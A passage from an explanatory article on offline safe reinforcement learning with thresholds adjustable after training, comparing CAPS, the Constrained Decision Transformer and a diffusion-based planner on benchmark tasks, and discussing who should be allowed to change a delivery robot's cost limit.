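CAPS counts the cost so far in the current episode, so its threshold applies to each episode rather than to the average over many episodes. Suppose it controls the delivery robot, and the two policies propose the detour and the shortcut. With a threshold of 3, the robot takes the detour on every trip, because the shortcut would have five crossings. It never offsets a trip above the threshold with trips below it. It also never takes the footpath, which neither policy proposes, so it earns 4 when it could have earned 8 within the limit. Training additional policies for intermediate trade-offs can help. In the experiments, four policies did better than two, but eight did little better than four.

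If the cost estimates are perfect, the expected cost of an episode is at most

max(the least achievable cost, the threshold) + Tε,

where T is the number of steps, and ε measures how much chance events in a single step can change the lowest cost still achievable. In an environment without chance, ε is zero and CAPS meets any threshold that is feasible. Otherwise the bound can be very loose. With 1,000 steps and ε = 0.1, a threshold of 20 guarantees only that the expected cost is at most 120.

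#### How well it meets thresholds it hasn't seen

Chemingui and colleagues tested two versions of CAPS, built on different learning algorithms, on 38 simulated tasks. Averaged over three thresholds, the better version stayed within the limit on 34 tasks and the other on 30, compared with 19 for the Constrained Decision Transformer. A breakdown by threshold gives a less comfortable picture. The first number in each row is the limit for the easier groups of tasks, and the second is the limit for Safety Gymnasium:

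| Cost limits | CAPS, first version | CAPS, second version | Constrained Decision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 10 | 18 of 38 | 15 | 11 |
| 10 and 20 | 28 | 24 | 16 |
| 15 and 30 | 31 | 29 | 19 |
| 20 and 40 | 33 | 32 | 20 |
| 30 and 60 | 33 | 34 | 22 |
| 40 and 80 | 33 | 35 | 25 |

CAPS does better than the Constrained Decision Transformer at every limit, but at the strictest one it fails on more than half of the tasks. Chemingui and colleagues consider this reasonable because the benchmark's designers intended higher limits, but failures at strict limits matter most to an operator.

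One cause may be that the two policies share most of a neural network. Sharing improved the overall results but made the careful policy less careful. In a task where a car drives to goals, the careful policy of one version had a cost close to zero when trained separately and about 20 when it shared a network. Lowering the threshold can't bring an agent's cost below that of its most careful policy.

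The better version of CAPS met the limit on all four button-pressing tasks, but its return on three of them was close to zero, on a scale where good performance is around 1.

#### Thresholds that change during an episode

Recent work also lets the limit change while the agent is acting. In *Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) plan many steps at once with a diffusion model, the kind of system that produces images by gradually removing noise. They argue that planning one step at a time lets small errors build up until the total cost is far from the limit.

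They aim to sample plans in proportion to

(how typical the plan is of the recorded data) × (1 if its cost is within the limit, otherwise 0) × exp(w × its return),

where w is a positive weight. In this formula the limit decides which plans are allowed, and the return only affects the choice among them. No return is high enough to justify a plan that breaks the limit, and cheap plans can't make up for costly ones.

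The trained system only approximates this. It learns to produce plans that suit a given limit, then adjusts them towards a higher return. The adjustment can also raise the cost, because the most rewarding behaviour in the recorded data is often the most costly. Chen and colleagues reduce this effect by lowering the recorded return of any plan that incurs a cost in its first few steps, since the agent will carry out those steps before it plans again.

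They report meeting the limit on 36 of 38 tasks in the same benchmark Chemingui and colleagues used. Because results for CAPS varied so much between limits, an operator would want to see the results for each limit separately before relying on this method at a strict setting. All of these systems are also restricted by the recordings they learn from. If no recorded trip used the detour, the robot is unlikely to find it when someone sets the limit to zero.

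#### Who holds the dial

If a threshold can be changed after training, whoever runs the system can set it instead of the designer. This is clearly an improvement for a drone's battery limit, because the farmer knows how much charge is left and bears the consequences of running out. Chemingui and colleagues also mention limits on water and fertiliser that change with regulations. A farmer could change the threshold to comply with a new rule on the day it takes effect.

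The delivery robot's operator could benefit in the same way. If new evidence showed that crossings were ten times more dangerous than previously thought, the operator could immediately cut the threshold to a tenth, provided the robot could meet it. But the operator could also raise the threshold from 0 to 5 before a busy holiday and more than double the return, without retraining the policy or telling anyone. People in the pedestrian zone would have no say in either change.

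A safety test at one setting gives little evidence about the others, so an inspector would have to test the robot across the full range the operator can select. The town could also set a maximum threshold that the operator can't override and require a log of every change.
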